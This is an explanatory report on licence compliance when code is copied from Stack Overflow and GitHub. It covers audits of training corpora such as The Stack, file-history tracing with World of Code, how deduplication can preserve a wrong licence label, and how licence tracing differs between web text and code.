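Baltes and Diehl studied the step that Lin took, copying code from an answer into a project. Copies without a link to Stack Overflow are harder to find than copies with one, so they searched in three ways. They wrote search patterns for the ten Java answers that GitHub files linked to most often, ran a clone detector on a sample of popular projects, and searched a much larger set of files for exact matches.

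| | Ten popular answers | Clone detector | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | 10 | 222 | 29,370 |
| Java files searched | 13.3 million | 445,000 | 1.7 million |
| Files with a copy | 4,198 | 297 | 1,369 |
| Copies with a link to Stack Overflow | 402 (9.6%) | 70 (23.6%) | 104 (7.6%) |

From these results, the researchers estimated that programmers credit at most a quarter of the snippets they copy. This estimate is somewhat generous. For the ten popular answers, the average share credited per snippet was 12.1%, and it reached 23.2% only when the researchers included files that linked to the answer or its question but had not matched their pattern.

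Even the links gave less credit than Stack Overflow wanted. Until May 2018, its terms set four conditions for credit: a visible mention of the site, a link to the question, the authors' names and links to their profiles. In a sample of 97 links, none met all four, and 89 gave the web address without the author's name. Baltes and Diehl doubt that the site could have enforced these conditions, because Creative Commons does not let licensors dictate exactly where a credit appears.

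Their best-known figure is that at most 1.8% of the repositories with copied code used it in a way compatible with the licence. A repository counted if it linked to Stack Overflow and had a compatible licence. None of the repositories used CC BY-SA, so the researchers counted GPL version 3 as compatible through the indirect route. The three searches found 60, 6 and 19 repositories that met both conditions, or 85 out of 4,822.

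In the study's tables, the three searches add up to 547 repositories (11%) that linked to Stack Overflow and 748 (16%) that used GPL version 3. Even if every project had given full credit, 84% would still have failed because of their own licence. The 1.8% compliance rate therefore reflects how poorly CC BY-SA suits software as well as how carelessly programmers copy. It also depends heavily on a few snippets, since more than two thirds of the repositories came from the search for the ten popular answers.

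The figure is an upper limit on compliance among projects that needed a licence. It does not mean that the other 98% broke the law, because some of the snippets may have been too short to need a licence.

### What programmers know about the licence

In October 2015, Baltes and Diehl surveyed 122 programmers who were active on both Stack Overflow and GitHub. 49% said they had given no credit the last time they copied a snippet, and 40% said they had added a link in a comment. The measured share of copies with a link is much lower, so either programmers who are careful about credit were more likely to reply, or people remember giving credit more often than they do.

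A later survey went to owners of projects in which the researchers had found a match. Of the 87 who replied, 67% did not know that they had to credit the source and 75% did not know which licence applied. One match was in a copy of OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, and its developers replaced the code after hearing about it.

Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues surveyed people who post code on Stack Overflow and people who copy it. Among 87 visitors who had copied code, 85% were unaware of the site's licence and 66% never checked for licence conflicts. The researchers' fuller account, *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code* (2018), also reports that 62% never credited the post and 79% never checked whether the snippet had come from somewhere else with an incompatible licence. Only that last check could have led Lin to Mara. About 9% said they had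 run into legal issues, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody could ask them what had happened. The researchers recruited these visitors through social media, a Thai technology site, a Java discussion group and an Italian university, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

The 201 people who replied to the other survey were among the site's most respected contributors. They knew more about the licence, but this hardly changed what they did. Of the 200 who posted code, 62% knew about the licence, yet 197 never stated a licence with their snippets and 69% never checked for conflicts. Many had little reason to check, because they usually wrote their answers from scratch. Only nine said they copied from open-source projects very frequently.

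The people whose code is copied most may not mind going uncredited. Baltes and Diehl contacted people who wrote the ten most-linked Java answers, and four replied. Three had not known about the licence when they posted, and none of the four cared much about credit for the snippet.

### Which way the code travelled

A clone detector treats both copies alike, so each study needed other evidence to decide which came first.

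An and colleagues compared the date of the post with the date the code entered the app's version history. One of their own cases shows the weakness of this method. Code from a question on Stack Overflow appeared in an app called Clover a day later, which suggests that the app copied it from the post. But the user who asked the question solved the problem himself the same day. He may have been a developer of the app who asked about unfinished code and saved it to the project once it worked.

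Edits can also make a copied snippet look older than its source, because a post keeps its creation date when its author changes the code. A study in the programme of MSR 2019, a conference on software repositories, found that 79% of the posts with snippets that GitHub code refers to had changed at least once.

Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues relied on what posters had written around the code. Many said they had borrowed or adapted it, and some named the file. This is the strongest evidence in any of the three studies, but it exists only if the copier acknowledged the copying. Code copied by someone like Jonas, who gives no source, would end up among the 65 pairs without evidence of copying. The researchers had the same problem outside Stack Overflow when they found a faulty function from the data-processing system Hadoop in two other popular projects. They could not tell whether the developers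 had taken it from Hadoop, a Stack Overflow answer or another website.

For their exact matches, Baltes and Diehl followed links in the answers to outside sources, dropped snippets that were also available elsewhere and removed matches in which the GitHub code was older than the post. The date check removed only 10 of 1,379 matches. They did not check dates in their other two searches, which supplied most of the repositories.

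The researchers did ask project owners about matches to the ten popular answers. Of the 74 who responded about a specific match, 43 (58%) confirmed that the code came from Stack Overflow, 20 said it did not and 11 did not know. Among the 20 who said no, 11 had copied the code from another source and the rest said that they or a colleague had written it. When the researchers rechecked those 20 matches, they judged eight to be short enough to be coincidental but thought the other 12 still looked like copies of the snippet. The 58% figure is probably too low, because owners can forget where code came from or prefer not to admit it. Still, it can be uncertain how code reached a project, even when a researcher would call the match a clear copy.

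An and colleagues had less success with this approach. They contacted 23 developers and received six replies. All six admitted copying from Stack Overflow in general, but one said he had inherited the snippet in question from another project.

### When a copy is not a violation

Each study reports potential violations or incompatible use. An and colleagues say they do not intend to judge whether anyone broke a licence. To call a match a violation, an auditor would also have to show that copyright protects the snippet and that the copier had no other permission.

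Baltes and Diehl cite the Dutch IT lawyer Arnoud Engelfriet on whether copyright protects a snippet. He suggests that code is not creative if two programmers would write substantially the same thing. He knows of no law behind the popular belief that anything under ten lines is free to copy, and thinks that more than a line or two of standard function calls would usually be enough for protection. The average code block on Stack Overflow has 12 lines, so many snippets could be protected. The three studies mostly used length or popularity as a stand-in for originality, but under Engelfriet's test, copyright might protect a clever six-line function and not a 20-line list of standard settings.

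Respondents to the survey by Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues often assumed that fair use covered their snippets. The researchers note that some legal systems, such as Germany's, have no concept of fair use. The same post could therefore be lawful in one country and infringe copyright in another.

It is just as hard to tell from the code whether someone had permission to copy it. If Jonas were Mara's username, she would have been free to publish her own function under both the GPL and CC BY-SA. An and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by comparing names, but many people use pseudonyms on Stack Overflow. The JFreeChart developer may also have been entitled to change the licence, if he owned all the code he posted. Other contributors state on their profile pages that anyone may use their snippets under MIT or Apache terms, or without any conditions. A tool that checks only the post would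 miss these statements.

Baltes and Diehl examined 169 answers in their search of popular projects and found that 21 linked to another source for the code. Only three of those sources had more permissive terms than Stack Overflow. Nine had no licence, so the post gave the only permission to copy.

### Newer data and coding models

The three studies describe Stack Overflow as it was in 2016 and 2017, so their numbers may be out of date. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) used newer data to repeat six studies of the security of code on the site, and four gave significantly different results. None of the six was about licences, but the licence studies have the same weakness because each used a single snapshot of posts that people continued to edit.

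Programmers now also ask many of their questions elsewhere. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that new posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 a month within six months of ChatGPT's release. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reviews work that found the remaining questions are more complex, which suggests that people now take routine ones to AI assistants. The snippets that Baltes and Diehl found across GitHub solved routine problems, such as displaying a file size in readable units.

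Copying may not have fallen along with the number of posts. Sergeyuk and colleagues analysed two years of activity logs from 800 programmers, half of whom used AI tools. The AI users came to rely more often on code from outside their editor, such as from the web, though programmers in a separate survey noticed little change in their own habits. This outside code could have come from a chatbot's answer as well as a Stack Overflow post, so the result cannot show which source people copied from.

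*Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?* (2024) measured copying from a model directly. It examined ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared while discussing issues (bugs and other tasks), and used the same clone detector as Baltes and Diehl to look for the generated code in the finished projects. Developers had used the generated code to resolve 12.78% of the issues, and in 5.83% they had used it unchanged. The shared conversations make it unusually easy to establish that code was copied from ChatGPT into a project, but they don't show what ChatGPT had learned the code from.

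A Stack Overflow answer at least has an author, a date and a URL. In *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (2026), developers discussing GitHub Copilot complained that they could not tell whether its suggestions came from open-source or proprietary code, which makes audits harder. If Lin had got Mara's function from such a tool with no source attached, she would not even have had Jonas's name to put in a comment.

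## Licence audits of The Stack and other open code corpora

Outsiders can audit a training corpus only if its makers publish it, and the largest open corpus of code is The Stack. BigCode, a research collaboration led by the AI companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released the first two versions in 2022 and 2024, and Hugging Face released a third in July 2026. The makers of all three versions tried to exclude copyleft code, but auditors found files from copyleft projects in the second. The makers take each file's licence label from the repository where they found the file, which is often not where its author first published it.

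### How BigCode built the first version

In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) took 220.92 million repository names from a public log of GitHub activity and managed to download 137.36 million of the repositories. These contained 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were distinct, so about nine in ten files were exact copies of others.

The researchers then took each repository's licence from GitHub if the owner had set one there. Otherwise they ran a program that searches for licence files, and it found none in more than 80% of the repositories. A repository counted as permissive only if every licence file in it seemed to contain a permissive licence. For the 30 programming languages in the first release, this filter reduced 29.6 terabytes of code to 3.1 terabytes.

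Many files appear in several repositories with different licences. Kocetkov and colleagues kept such a file if at least one of the repositories had a permissive licence, because they wanted to keep MIT files that GPL projects had lawfully copied. They acknowledged that the rule also lets in files wrongly copied from a GPL project into a permissive one. If Lin had copied Mara's function as a separate file, it would have passed the filter this way.

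The Stack's first list of permissive licences mistakenly included the Mozilla Public License, the LGPL and the Eclipse Public License, which are weak copyleft. Code under these licences made up less than 0.5% of the Python files. Version 1.1 of the dataset removed this code and extended the list to 193 permissive licences, according to BigCode's paper *The Stack*.

Each file in the dataset is listed with a repository name, but this name does not reliably identify the file's author. If several permissively licensed repositories contained the file, the dataset lists only the first in alphabetical order, according to BigCode's *the-stack-dedup*. A file that Zoe wrote and Adam copied could therefore appear under Adam's name.

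### What changed in versions 2 and 3

| | Version 1 (2022) | Version 2 (2024) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | GitHub, downloaded 2021–2022 | Software Heritage archive, September 2023 | GitHub, downloaded by August 2025 |
| Full size | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Where a file's licence label comes from | The whole repository | GitHub's record for the repository or, if there is none, licence files in the same folder or above it | Licence files in the same folder or above it |
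| Files with no licence found | Left out | Kept | Kept |
| What users download | The files | Identifiers for the files | The files |

The most important change for licensing is that versions 2 and 3 include files for which the makers found no licence. Whoever wrote such a file has normally given nobody permission to copy it. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) still excluded copyleft code because they were unsure how the copyleft community felt about AI training and because there was relatively little of this code.

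GitHub's records gave a licence for only about 3% of the repositories in The Stack v2. For the rest, the researchers ran ScanCode on files with names such as LICENSE or README and applied each licence it found to everything in the same folder and its subfolders. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes a corpus built in much the same way. If an MIT repository contains a folder with its own GPL licence file, version 3 assigns both licences to the files in that folder and excludes them. But if the person who copied the folder into the repository did not copy the GPL file, the files count as MIT. Both versions also miss licence notices at the top of ordinary source files, because ScanCode is run only on files with names like LICENSE or README.

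Version 2 of The Stack contains identifiers from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, rather than the code itself. Anyone can use these identifiers to retrieve the files. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) lists the other metadata for each file, including the repository's name, the branch, the commit dates and the detected licences. Because an identifier depends only on a file's contents, auditors can look for the same file in other archives without downloading the corpus.

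Programmers can check whether The Stack includes their repositories and ask BigCode to remove them. Before BigCode trained its StarCoder2 models on version 2, 91 users and organisations had opted out, which removed 1,561 repositories and 22,066 files. BigCode still processes these requests for version 1, and its latest release leaves out repositories whose owners opted out before 29 July 2026. But the process works by account, so if Mara asked BigCode to remove her repositories, Lin's copy would stay.

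Code can also enter the training data through Stack Overflow posts. Lozhkov and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on 11.4 million Stack Overflow questions and their answers, in addition to the repositories. They replaced posters' names with labels such as `username_1`, so a model could have learned Mara's function from Jonas's answer without seeing even his name. An audit of the repository files would not find that copy.

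Version 3 covers 224 million repositories, but Hugging Face took only one snapshot of each, without its history, and skipped forks with fewer than five stars. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article about the release, notes that a 2025 copy of GitHub includes a substantial amount of code that AI models wrote or helped to write. If a model reproduces Mara's function and a user publishes it under MIT, the next corpus may therefore include it as new MIT-licensed code.

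### Corpora that reuse The Stack

Other open corpora start from The Stack and filter it more strictly. *Common Corpus* (2025) took 283 billion tokens of code from versions 1 and 2 and kept only files with permissive licences. Common Pile's *Stack V2* filters version 2 by repository. If a repository has several licences, all of them must be on the Blue Oak Council's list of permissive licences. Both corpora avoid the problem of files without a licence.

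Neither filter can detect that a permissive label is wrong. Lin's repository contains only an MIT licence, so it would pass even Common Pile's test. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which uses 26.6 billion tokens from version 1, describes the repository filter as a heuristic that does not guarantee the licence of each file. Its example is a permissive repository that includes someone else's library under other terms. Jahanshahi and colleagues cite a study which found that, in about half of the GitHub projects it examined, the main licence did not reflect all the licences inside the project.

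### How World of Code finds the first copy

To check a file's licence label, an auditor needs to know where else the file has appeared and when. World of Code, a research archive, collects the version histories of nearly all public repositories and contains more than 26 billion different versions of files. It relies on git, the version-control system most programmers use. Git identifies each file by a hash of its length and contents, regardless of its name or location. Each commit, or saved set of changes, carries a date.

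The tracing works as follows:

1. Compute the hash of a file from the training corpus.
2. Find every commit in the archive that added a file with this hash to a project.
3. Sort these commits by date.
4. Treat the project with the earliest commit as the origin and all the others as copiers.
5. Compare the origin's licence with the licence of the copier or the label in the corpus.

World of Code first groups forks of the same project, so an ordinary fork does not count as a separate copier. If Mara committed her file in 2015 and Lin committed an identical one in 2019, the method would treat Mara's project as the origin and report the GPL as the licence.

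### Licence risk in 1.8 billion pairs of projects

Jahanshahi and colleagues applied this method to the whole archive and found 1,815,996,757 pairs of projects in which one had apparently copied at least one file from the other. They removed pairs where the same account owned both projects, which left 1,788,541,220.

Each pair links a copier to the earliest project, even if the copier took the file from a later one. If 500 projects took Mara's file from Lin, the network would contain up to 500 pairs with Mara's project and none showing that Lin spread the file. The pairs therefore far outnumber the files or original projects with a problem.

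The researchers then rated the licences in each pair. Their full matrix also covers Creative Commons licences and the public domain, but these four families account for the main results:

| From / to | Permissive | Copyleft | Weak copyleft | No licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | No issue | No issue | No issue | Low risk |
| Copyleft | High risk | No issue | High risk | High risk |
| Weak copyleft | Low risk | No issue | No issue | High risk |
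| No licence | High risk | High risk | High risk | High risk |

Suppose Mara had published her code without a licence and Lin had copied it into her own MIT-licensed project. The matrix rates this as high risk because Mara kept all her rights, so Lin had no permission to copy the code or offer it to others. If Mara had instead chosen the MIT licence and Lin's project had no licence, the matrix would rate the risk as low. Lin could copy the code if she kept Mara's notice, but people who found it in Lin's project might not know what they could do with it.

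When projects had more than one licence, the researchers based their main results on the least risky combination in each pair. If Mara's project is under the GPL and Lin's contains both MIT and GPL licence files, they count the pair as GPL to GPL and find no issue, even if Lin put Mara's file in the MIT part.

| | At least 1 shared file | At least 10 shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | About 1.8 billion | 212 million |
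| High risk | 55% | 39% |
| Low risk | 14% | About 13% |
| No issue | 30% | 48% |

The study's best-known figure, that 39.4% of project combinations are at potential risk, matches the high-risk share of the 212 million pairs with at least ten shared files. It is not a share of all 1.8 billion pairs, of which 55% are high-risk. Including low-risk pairs raises the shares to about 52% and 69% respectively. Using the riskiest combination of licences instead of the safest would raise the high-risk shares to 51% and 63%.

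Missing licences have a large effect on these results. In 605 million pairs, about a third of the total, neither project has a licence. These pairs show how often programmers copy code without clear permission, but they are not evidence of GPL code being republished under the MIT licence.

Of the 57,341 sampled pairs, 1,396 (2.43%) had a declared dependency. The sample included only high-risk pairs with at least ten shared files. The researchers took at least 1,000 pairs from each of 16 licence combinations, so rare combinations are overrepresented. The rate varied little between combinations, from 1.40% to 4.30%. The search for dependencies covered 11 languages but left out C, C++, PHP and Ruby, so it could not have found any in those four. The 2.43% is therefore not a rate for all reuse.

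The researchers also tested whether a project's licence affects how often others copy from it, controlling for the project's size, age, activity and popularity. Permissive licences were associated with more copying in Python, C/C++ and JavaScript, but had no clear effect in other languages. Copyleft licences were generally associated with less copying, except in JavaScript, where they were associated with more. A copyleft licence therefore does not reliably prevent other projects from copying code.

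### Wrong origins in The Stack v2

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, used World of Code to check the labels in two training versions of The Stack v2. The larger version, "full", has 582,933,549 different files. The smaller, "smol", covers 17 widely used languages and has 87,175,702.

In the full version, 90,303,809 files (15.49%) also appeared in other projects. For 60,871,173 of these, or 67.41%, The Stack named a different project from the one where World of Code found the earliest commit. This often made no difference to the licence: in 38.4 million cases, both projects were permissive or neither had a licence. The licences disagreed for the remaining 22,460,445 files, in four ways:

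| Label in The Stack v2 | Licence of the earliest project | Files in full | Files in smol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | None found | 10,257,891 | 721,920 |
| None found | Permissive | 9,309,959 | 658,085 |
| None found | Restrictive | 1,868,500 | 193,358 |
| Permissive | Restrictive | 1,024,095 | 92,633 |
| Total | | 22,460,445 | 1,665,996 |

The last row is the closest match to Mara's case. It contains about a million files that The Stack offers as permissive although the earliest known copy was in a project with a restrictive licence. Together, the two restrictive rows contain 2,892,595 files, which is 12.88% of the licence disagreements but only about 0.5% of all files in the full version. The corresponding total for smol is 285,991 files, or 0.33% of all its files.

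The 9.3 million files in the second row are less worrying, because their authors probably gave more permission than the label indicates. The 10.3 million in the first row are harder to judge, because some of the projects they come from may have a permissive licence that World of Code missed. BigCode looked for licences in README files, but World of Code's licence map uses only files with "license" in their path.

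This limitation can also hide copyleft code. GPL projects often put their licence in a file named COPYING, which the map would miss unless the word "license" appeared elsewhere in the path. Such a project could count as having no licence, which would leave its files out of the two restrictive rows.

Dropping files without a label, as *Common Corpus* does, would remove the files in the second and third rows of the table. Those in the first and last rows would remain because they have permissive labels.

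The smaller version, smol, has a lower share of restrictive files than the full version, but this does not prove that its extra filtering worked. Smol should have been a subset of the full version, yet Jahanshahi and Mockus found only 26% of smol's files in their list for the full version, so they were in effect comparing two different collections.

The same histories show that some of the code is outdated. In smol, 19,944 files had a later version whose commit message mentioned a fix for a known security flaw, so a model can learn the faulty version of a file years after its author fixed it.

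### An earlier search for copyleft files

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements in Large Language Model Training Datasets*, had already audited several corpora with a simpler method. They listed 53 language models trained on code files and identified their training datasets. They then collected files from projects with strong copyleft licences such as the GPL, and searched the datasets they could obtain for identical files. They did not test the models' output.

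An audit of 514 million files in code datasets found that 38 million, or about 7.4%, were exact duplicates of files in a collection of copyleft-licensed code. Every dataset contained some of these duplicates, including those whose makers had selected repositories by licence.

This method does not account for which copy came first. An MIT file that a GPL project has lawfully copied would count as a duplicate, although anyone may still use it under MIT. This is probably one reason the figure is so much higher than the 0.5% in the later audit of The Stack v2, which counted a file only if its earliest known project had a restrictive licence. The audits also covered different datasets, so the figures do not show that corpora improved.

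Katzy and colleagues separately counted comments at the top of files, where programmers often put a copyright notice. Of 171 million such comments, 16 million (9.4%) contained a strong copyleft licence. Another 7 million discouraged copying without naming a licence. These numbers cannot be added to the 38 million duplicates, because the same file may appear in both counts.

A GPL notice inside a file is better evidence that the file is under the GPL than an identical copy in a GPL project, since the notice usually refers to that particular file. The notice stays in the file when someone copies the whole file into an MIT repository, but a filter that checks only separate licence files would miss it. Some notices offer a choice between the GPL and a permissive licence, so searching only for the GPL's name would overcount licence problems.

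### Where tracing whole files fails

Whole-file tracing misses snippets such as Lin's copy of Mara's function. World of Code would treat Lin's larger file as original and report MIT.

Small edits cause the same failure. If someone copies a GPL file and deletes the notice at the top, the shortened file has a new hash, and its earliest commit is in the copier's project. The method would then attribute the file to the copier. An exact search is therefore least reliable when the copier has removed the evidence of the licence, deliberately or not.

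Even when the hashes match, the earliest commit may not be the author's. Mara might have published her file on her own website in 2014 and put it on GitHub only in 2020, a year after Lin did. World of Code would then list Lin as the origin. A commit's date can also be wrong, because it comes from the programmer's computer. Jahanshahi and Mockus could not link about 2.5% of the files in The Stack v2 to any commit, and they note that files from outside open-source projects may have no identifiable origin.

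A duplicate can also have a valid second licence if the copyright holder released the file under both licences. The copy-network study removed pairs with the same owner, but this would not exclude cases where the copyright holder used two accounts or gave a company separate permission. Jahanshahi and Mockus describe no such exclusion in their audit of The Stack.

Jahanshahi and colleagues used each project's most recent licence, which may differ from the one in force when the copying took place. They cite research that found that both the original authors and people who reused their files had changed the licences in copied files. Normally only the original authors' changes are valid, but comparing licences alone doesn't show who made a change.

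Finally, both studies apply a project's licence to all its files, so an MIT file in a GPL project is counted as restrictive. When He and colleagues checked the licences of individual files by hand, they confirmed only 12% of their candidate conflicts. Nobody has done a similar check on the 2.9 million files counted as restrictive in The Stack v2, so these are best treated as candidates to investigate.

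### How deduplication can keep the wrong copy

Corpus makers remove near-duplicates because repeated files make models worse. Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models on permissively licensed Python code and tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Removing near-duplicates raised the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts from 27.21% to 37.00%.

The Stack's makers measure how similar two files are with the Jaccard index. For versions 2 and 3, they divide each file into runs of five tokens and compare the two sets of runs, *A* and *B*:

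J(*A*, *B*) = runs in both files / runs in either file

Suppose Mara's file has 200 different runs, an edited copy has 210, and they share 180. The index is 180 / (200 + 210 − 180) = 0.78. This is above the threshold of 0.7, so the two files count as near-duplicates.

Comparing every file with every other would take too long, so the software estimates the Jaccard index with MinHash. It applies 256 different hash functions to the runs in each file and records the smallest result from each function. The share of these 256 results that two files have in common estimates their Jaccard index. Locality-sensitive hashing then finds files that are likely to have many results in common. The software groups similar files, and one file from each group stays in the corpus.

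This process finds a file with its licence notice removed, which exact matching cannot do, but it does not find snippets. For example, if Mara's 20-line function has 120 runs and Lin pasted it into a file with 2,400 runs, the index is only 120 / 2,400 = 0.05.

The choice of which file to keep can then fix the wrong licence label in place. Suppose that three repositories contain the same file:

| Repository | Licence | Stars | File first committed | Repository created |
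|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's | GPL | 4 | 2015 | 2015 |
| Sam's | None | 30 | 2017 | 2016 |
| Lin's | MIT | 900 | 2019 | 2012 |

In version 1, the file passes the licence filter because Lin's repository has a permissive licence. In version 2, the filter excludes Mara's copy because its licence is copyleft, which leaves Sam's and Lin's. Lozhkov and colleagues then preferred files from repositories with more stars and forks, and used the latest commit date to break ties, so they would keep Lin's copy and its MIT label.

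According to *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026), the code that produced version 2 of the dataset ranked copies by licence first, then by stars, forks and latest revision. This differs slightly from the published description, but the result for Mara's file is the same. BigCode's simpler script, which other teams can run on their own data, keeps whichever copy came first in the input, so the licence label may depend only on the order of the files.

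For version 3, Hugging Face ranked near-duplicates by stars, then forks, then whether the licence was permissive, and finally by the age of the repository. Because a repository can be much older than a file in it, even the last test would choose Lin's copy here. She created her repository in 2012 and added Mara's file seven years later.

Lin's copy would have been wrongly labelled MIT even without deduplication, but deduplication removes other copies that could have raised doubts about that label. If Mara had chosen no licence instead of the GPL, all three copies would have passed the filter in version 2. An auditor who saw them together might have asked why only the latest one was under MIT, but only Lin's copy remains after deduplication.

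### What a corrected filter would do

A filter has to handle copying in both directions. The table compares three possible rules, assuming the archive contains the original file and its correct date.

| Rule | GPL file copied into an MIT project | MIT file copied into a GPL project |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a file if any copy is permissive | Wrongly kept | Rightly kept |
| Drop a file if any copy is copyleft | Rightly dropped | Wrongly dropped |
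| Use the licence of the earliest copy | Rightly dropped | Rightly kept |

Version 1 of The Stack followed the rule in the top row. A corpus maker who deleted every exact duplicate that Katzy and colleagues reported would follow the rule in the middle row. Only the earliest-copy rule gives the right answer in both cases, but it needs file histories, which The Stack's filters do not use.

To apply it, a corpus maker would need to:

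1. Group exact and near-duplicate files before excluding any of them because of their licence.
2. Use a wider archive to find the earliest commit in each group.
3. Read the licence that applied on that date, starting with any notice in the file itself, then the folder and the repository.
4. Check whether the owner has also released the file on other terms.
5. Apply the result to every copy in the group, and set uncertain cases aside for review.

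The order of filtering and grouping matters. If the filter removes Mara's GPL copy first, as in version 2, the later steps can't take it into account. If all three copies were grouped together first, the 2015 commit would show that Mara's was the earliest, and the filter would exclude Lin's copy too.

Chopra ran BigCode's script on the full histories of 306 repositories and found that it kept the current version of only about half of the files. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest beforehand raised that share to 94% with almost no extra work. A corpus maker could therefore keep the newest permissive version of a file for training and store the original author, notice and licence with it.

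Grouping near-duplicates can also exclude independent work. Two files can be 70% similar because both follow a standard template, and if one is under the GPL, the filter could exclude the other. The software also joins files in chains, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three can end up in one group even if A and C have little in common. A reviewer would have to compare each doubtful file directly with the supposed original.

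Version 3 provides some of the data needed. The full release keeps all the near-duplicates that passed the licence filter, with a number for each group, and lists the repositories that contain each exact file. But it leaves out files with non-permissive licences and has no commit history, so a user would still need World of Code or Software Heritage to find Mara's original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* describes CodeCommons, a project hosted by Software Heritage that aims to attach provenance, licences and attribution to code used for training.

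## How tracing web text differs from tracing code

Most of the methods described so far rely on licence files and dated version histories, which few web pages have. The differences are easiest to see in a corpus that holds both text and code. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe one in *The Common Pile v0.1*, with 30 sources and about 7.6 terabytes of data, 63% of it source code. They accepted only works in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. This rule excludes works under Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations.

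### A web page, an answer and a source file

Suppose Mara also explains her function in a tutorial on her small website, under the Creative Commons licence CC BY, which requires only credit. The function is now public in her tutorial, her GPL repository, Jonas's answer and Lin's MIT project.

To find openly licensed web pages, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for Creative Commons markers. A marker may refer to a single photo on a page whose text has no licence, so they checked the 1,000 domains with the most text by hand. They kept the 537 where the licence covered all the text. Mara's website would be too small to be among the 1,000 domains they checked, so the corpus would leave out her tutorial even though its licence is valid.

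Jonas's answer would get into the training dataset more easily. Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, puts every post under CC BY-SA, and the researchers accepted that licence for the whole collection. They saved each question, with its answers and comments, as one document. Each document can therefore have many authors, some of whom may have posted code they had no right to license.

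The researchers used the licence labels from The Stack v2 for source files and required every licence in a repository to be open. They accept share-alike terms for text but only permissive licences for code, so Mara's repository fails and Lin's passes. The corpus would therefore include the two copies Mara never authorised but exclude the versions she published herself.

| | Web page | Stack Exchange answer | Source file |
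|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the licence | Marker on the page | The site's terms | Label in The Stack v2 |
| Further check | People reviewed the largest domains | None described for single posts | All licences in the repository must be open |
| Size collected | 260 GB | 104 GB | 4,775 GB |
| Size after filtering for training | 58 GB | 90 GB | 260 GB |

*MixtureVitae* describes a smaller corpus, of 211 billion tokens, with looser rules for web pages. Its makers approved a list of government domains and about 50 other sites. They also accepted a page from any other site if it contained a phrase such as "CC-BY-SA" and no restrictive phrase such as "all rights reserved". Mara's tutorial could pass this test, but so could an unlicensed article with a Creative Commons photo. The makers rate code from The Stack as riskier than text with an explicit open licence.

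### How the Common Pile screened for licence laundering

Kandpal and colleagues describe licence laundering as a common pitfall when building corpora. Their main defence was to use only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They therefore rejected the research index OpenAlex, a collection of video transcripts called YouTube Commons, and a dataset of posts from the discussion site Hacker News.

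YouTube lets anyone who uploads a video label it CC BY, and the researchers found licence laundering "rampant" there. They hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that consistently published original, openly licensed speech, then transcribed 1.1 million of their videos. They also collected about 330,000 independent wikis and removed documents from wikis that seemed to contain a lot of laundering, such as collections of song lyrics.

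This approach depends on judging publishers, so a copied article on a trusted site can still get through. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that finding every case is very hard. They do not describe a similar selection of trustworthy owners for code, their largest source, so wrongly labelled files such as Lin's can still get in.

The two corpora also differ in whether they allow text written by AI models. Kandpal and colleagues avoided it because it is unclear whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed data. *MixtureVitae* allows such text if the model has a permissive licence and the material used to prompt it was permissively licensed or in the public domain. However, a model's licence does not show what data the model was trained on. If an Apache-licensed model had memorised Mara's function, the function could enter the corpus through the model's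 output with no sign of the GPL.

### Where the licence appears and what it covers

Code often comes with a LICENSE file or an SPDX tag, but website owners state the same licence in many ways. Some use only an image badge, which text searches often miss. Others contradict themselves, as in "All rights reserved / CC-BY". Kandpal and colleagues found no reliable way to identify licensed web text automatically and often relied on human review. Of the 1,000 large domains they checked, 463 failed even though their pages contained a Creative Commons marker.

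Licences for web text are hard to trace partly because a "work" in copyright law does not necessarily correspond to one file, document or HTML tag, as Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*. A program can detect that a page links to a licence, but no automated method can tell which item on the page the licence covers.

A single document can contain text under different copyright terms. Code has a similar problem when a repository includes someone else's library, but folders and file headers often help to separate the parts. Text has fewer such boundaries. A US government report may be in the public domain and still quote a book under copyright. On the research-paper site arXiv, every abstract is free of copyright restrictions under the CC0 dedication, while the paper itself may have a much stricter licence.

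A dataset's own licence can also cause confusion about the licences of the documents in it. Dolma, a large web corpus, has an open licence that covers the collection but not the documents. Baack and colleagues report that many people nevertheless believe the documents are openly licensed.

### Consent signals

A website's owner can also use robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated crawlers should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and the file is not a copyright licence. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that found a sharp mid-2023 rise in the number of sites blocking AI crawlers, and substantial inconsistencies between sites' robots.txt files and their terms of service. An auditor may therefore find both an open licence and an instruction not to crawl the same page.

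Baack and colleagues point out that current signals mostly control who may crawl a site, not what they may do with the data. Some owners who object to AI training therefore block Common Crawl completely, which also affects researchers and non-profit groups. A new block may also come too late, because the Common Pile uses snapshots going back to 2013.

The Stack's opt-out process for code uses GitHub accounts to check who is asking. This gives some evidence that the person has rights in the repository, whereas robots.txt shows only what the website's operator wants. Neither signal covers copies on other sites or accounts.

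### How often licence notices survive

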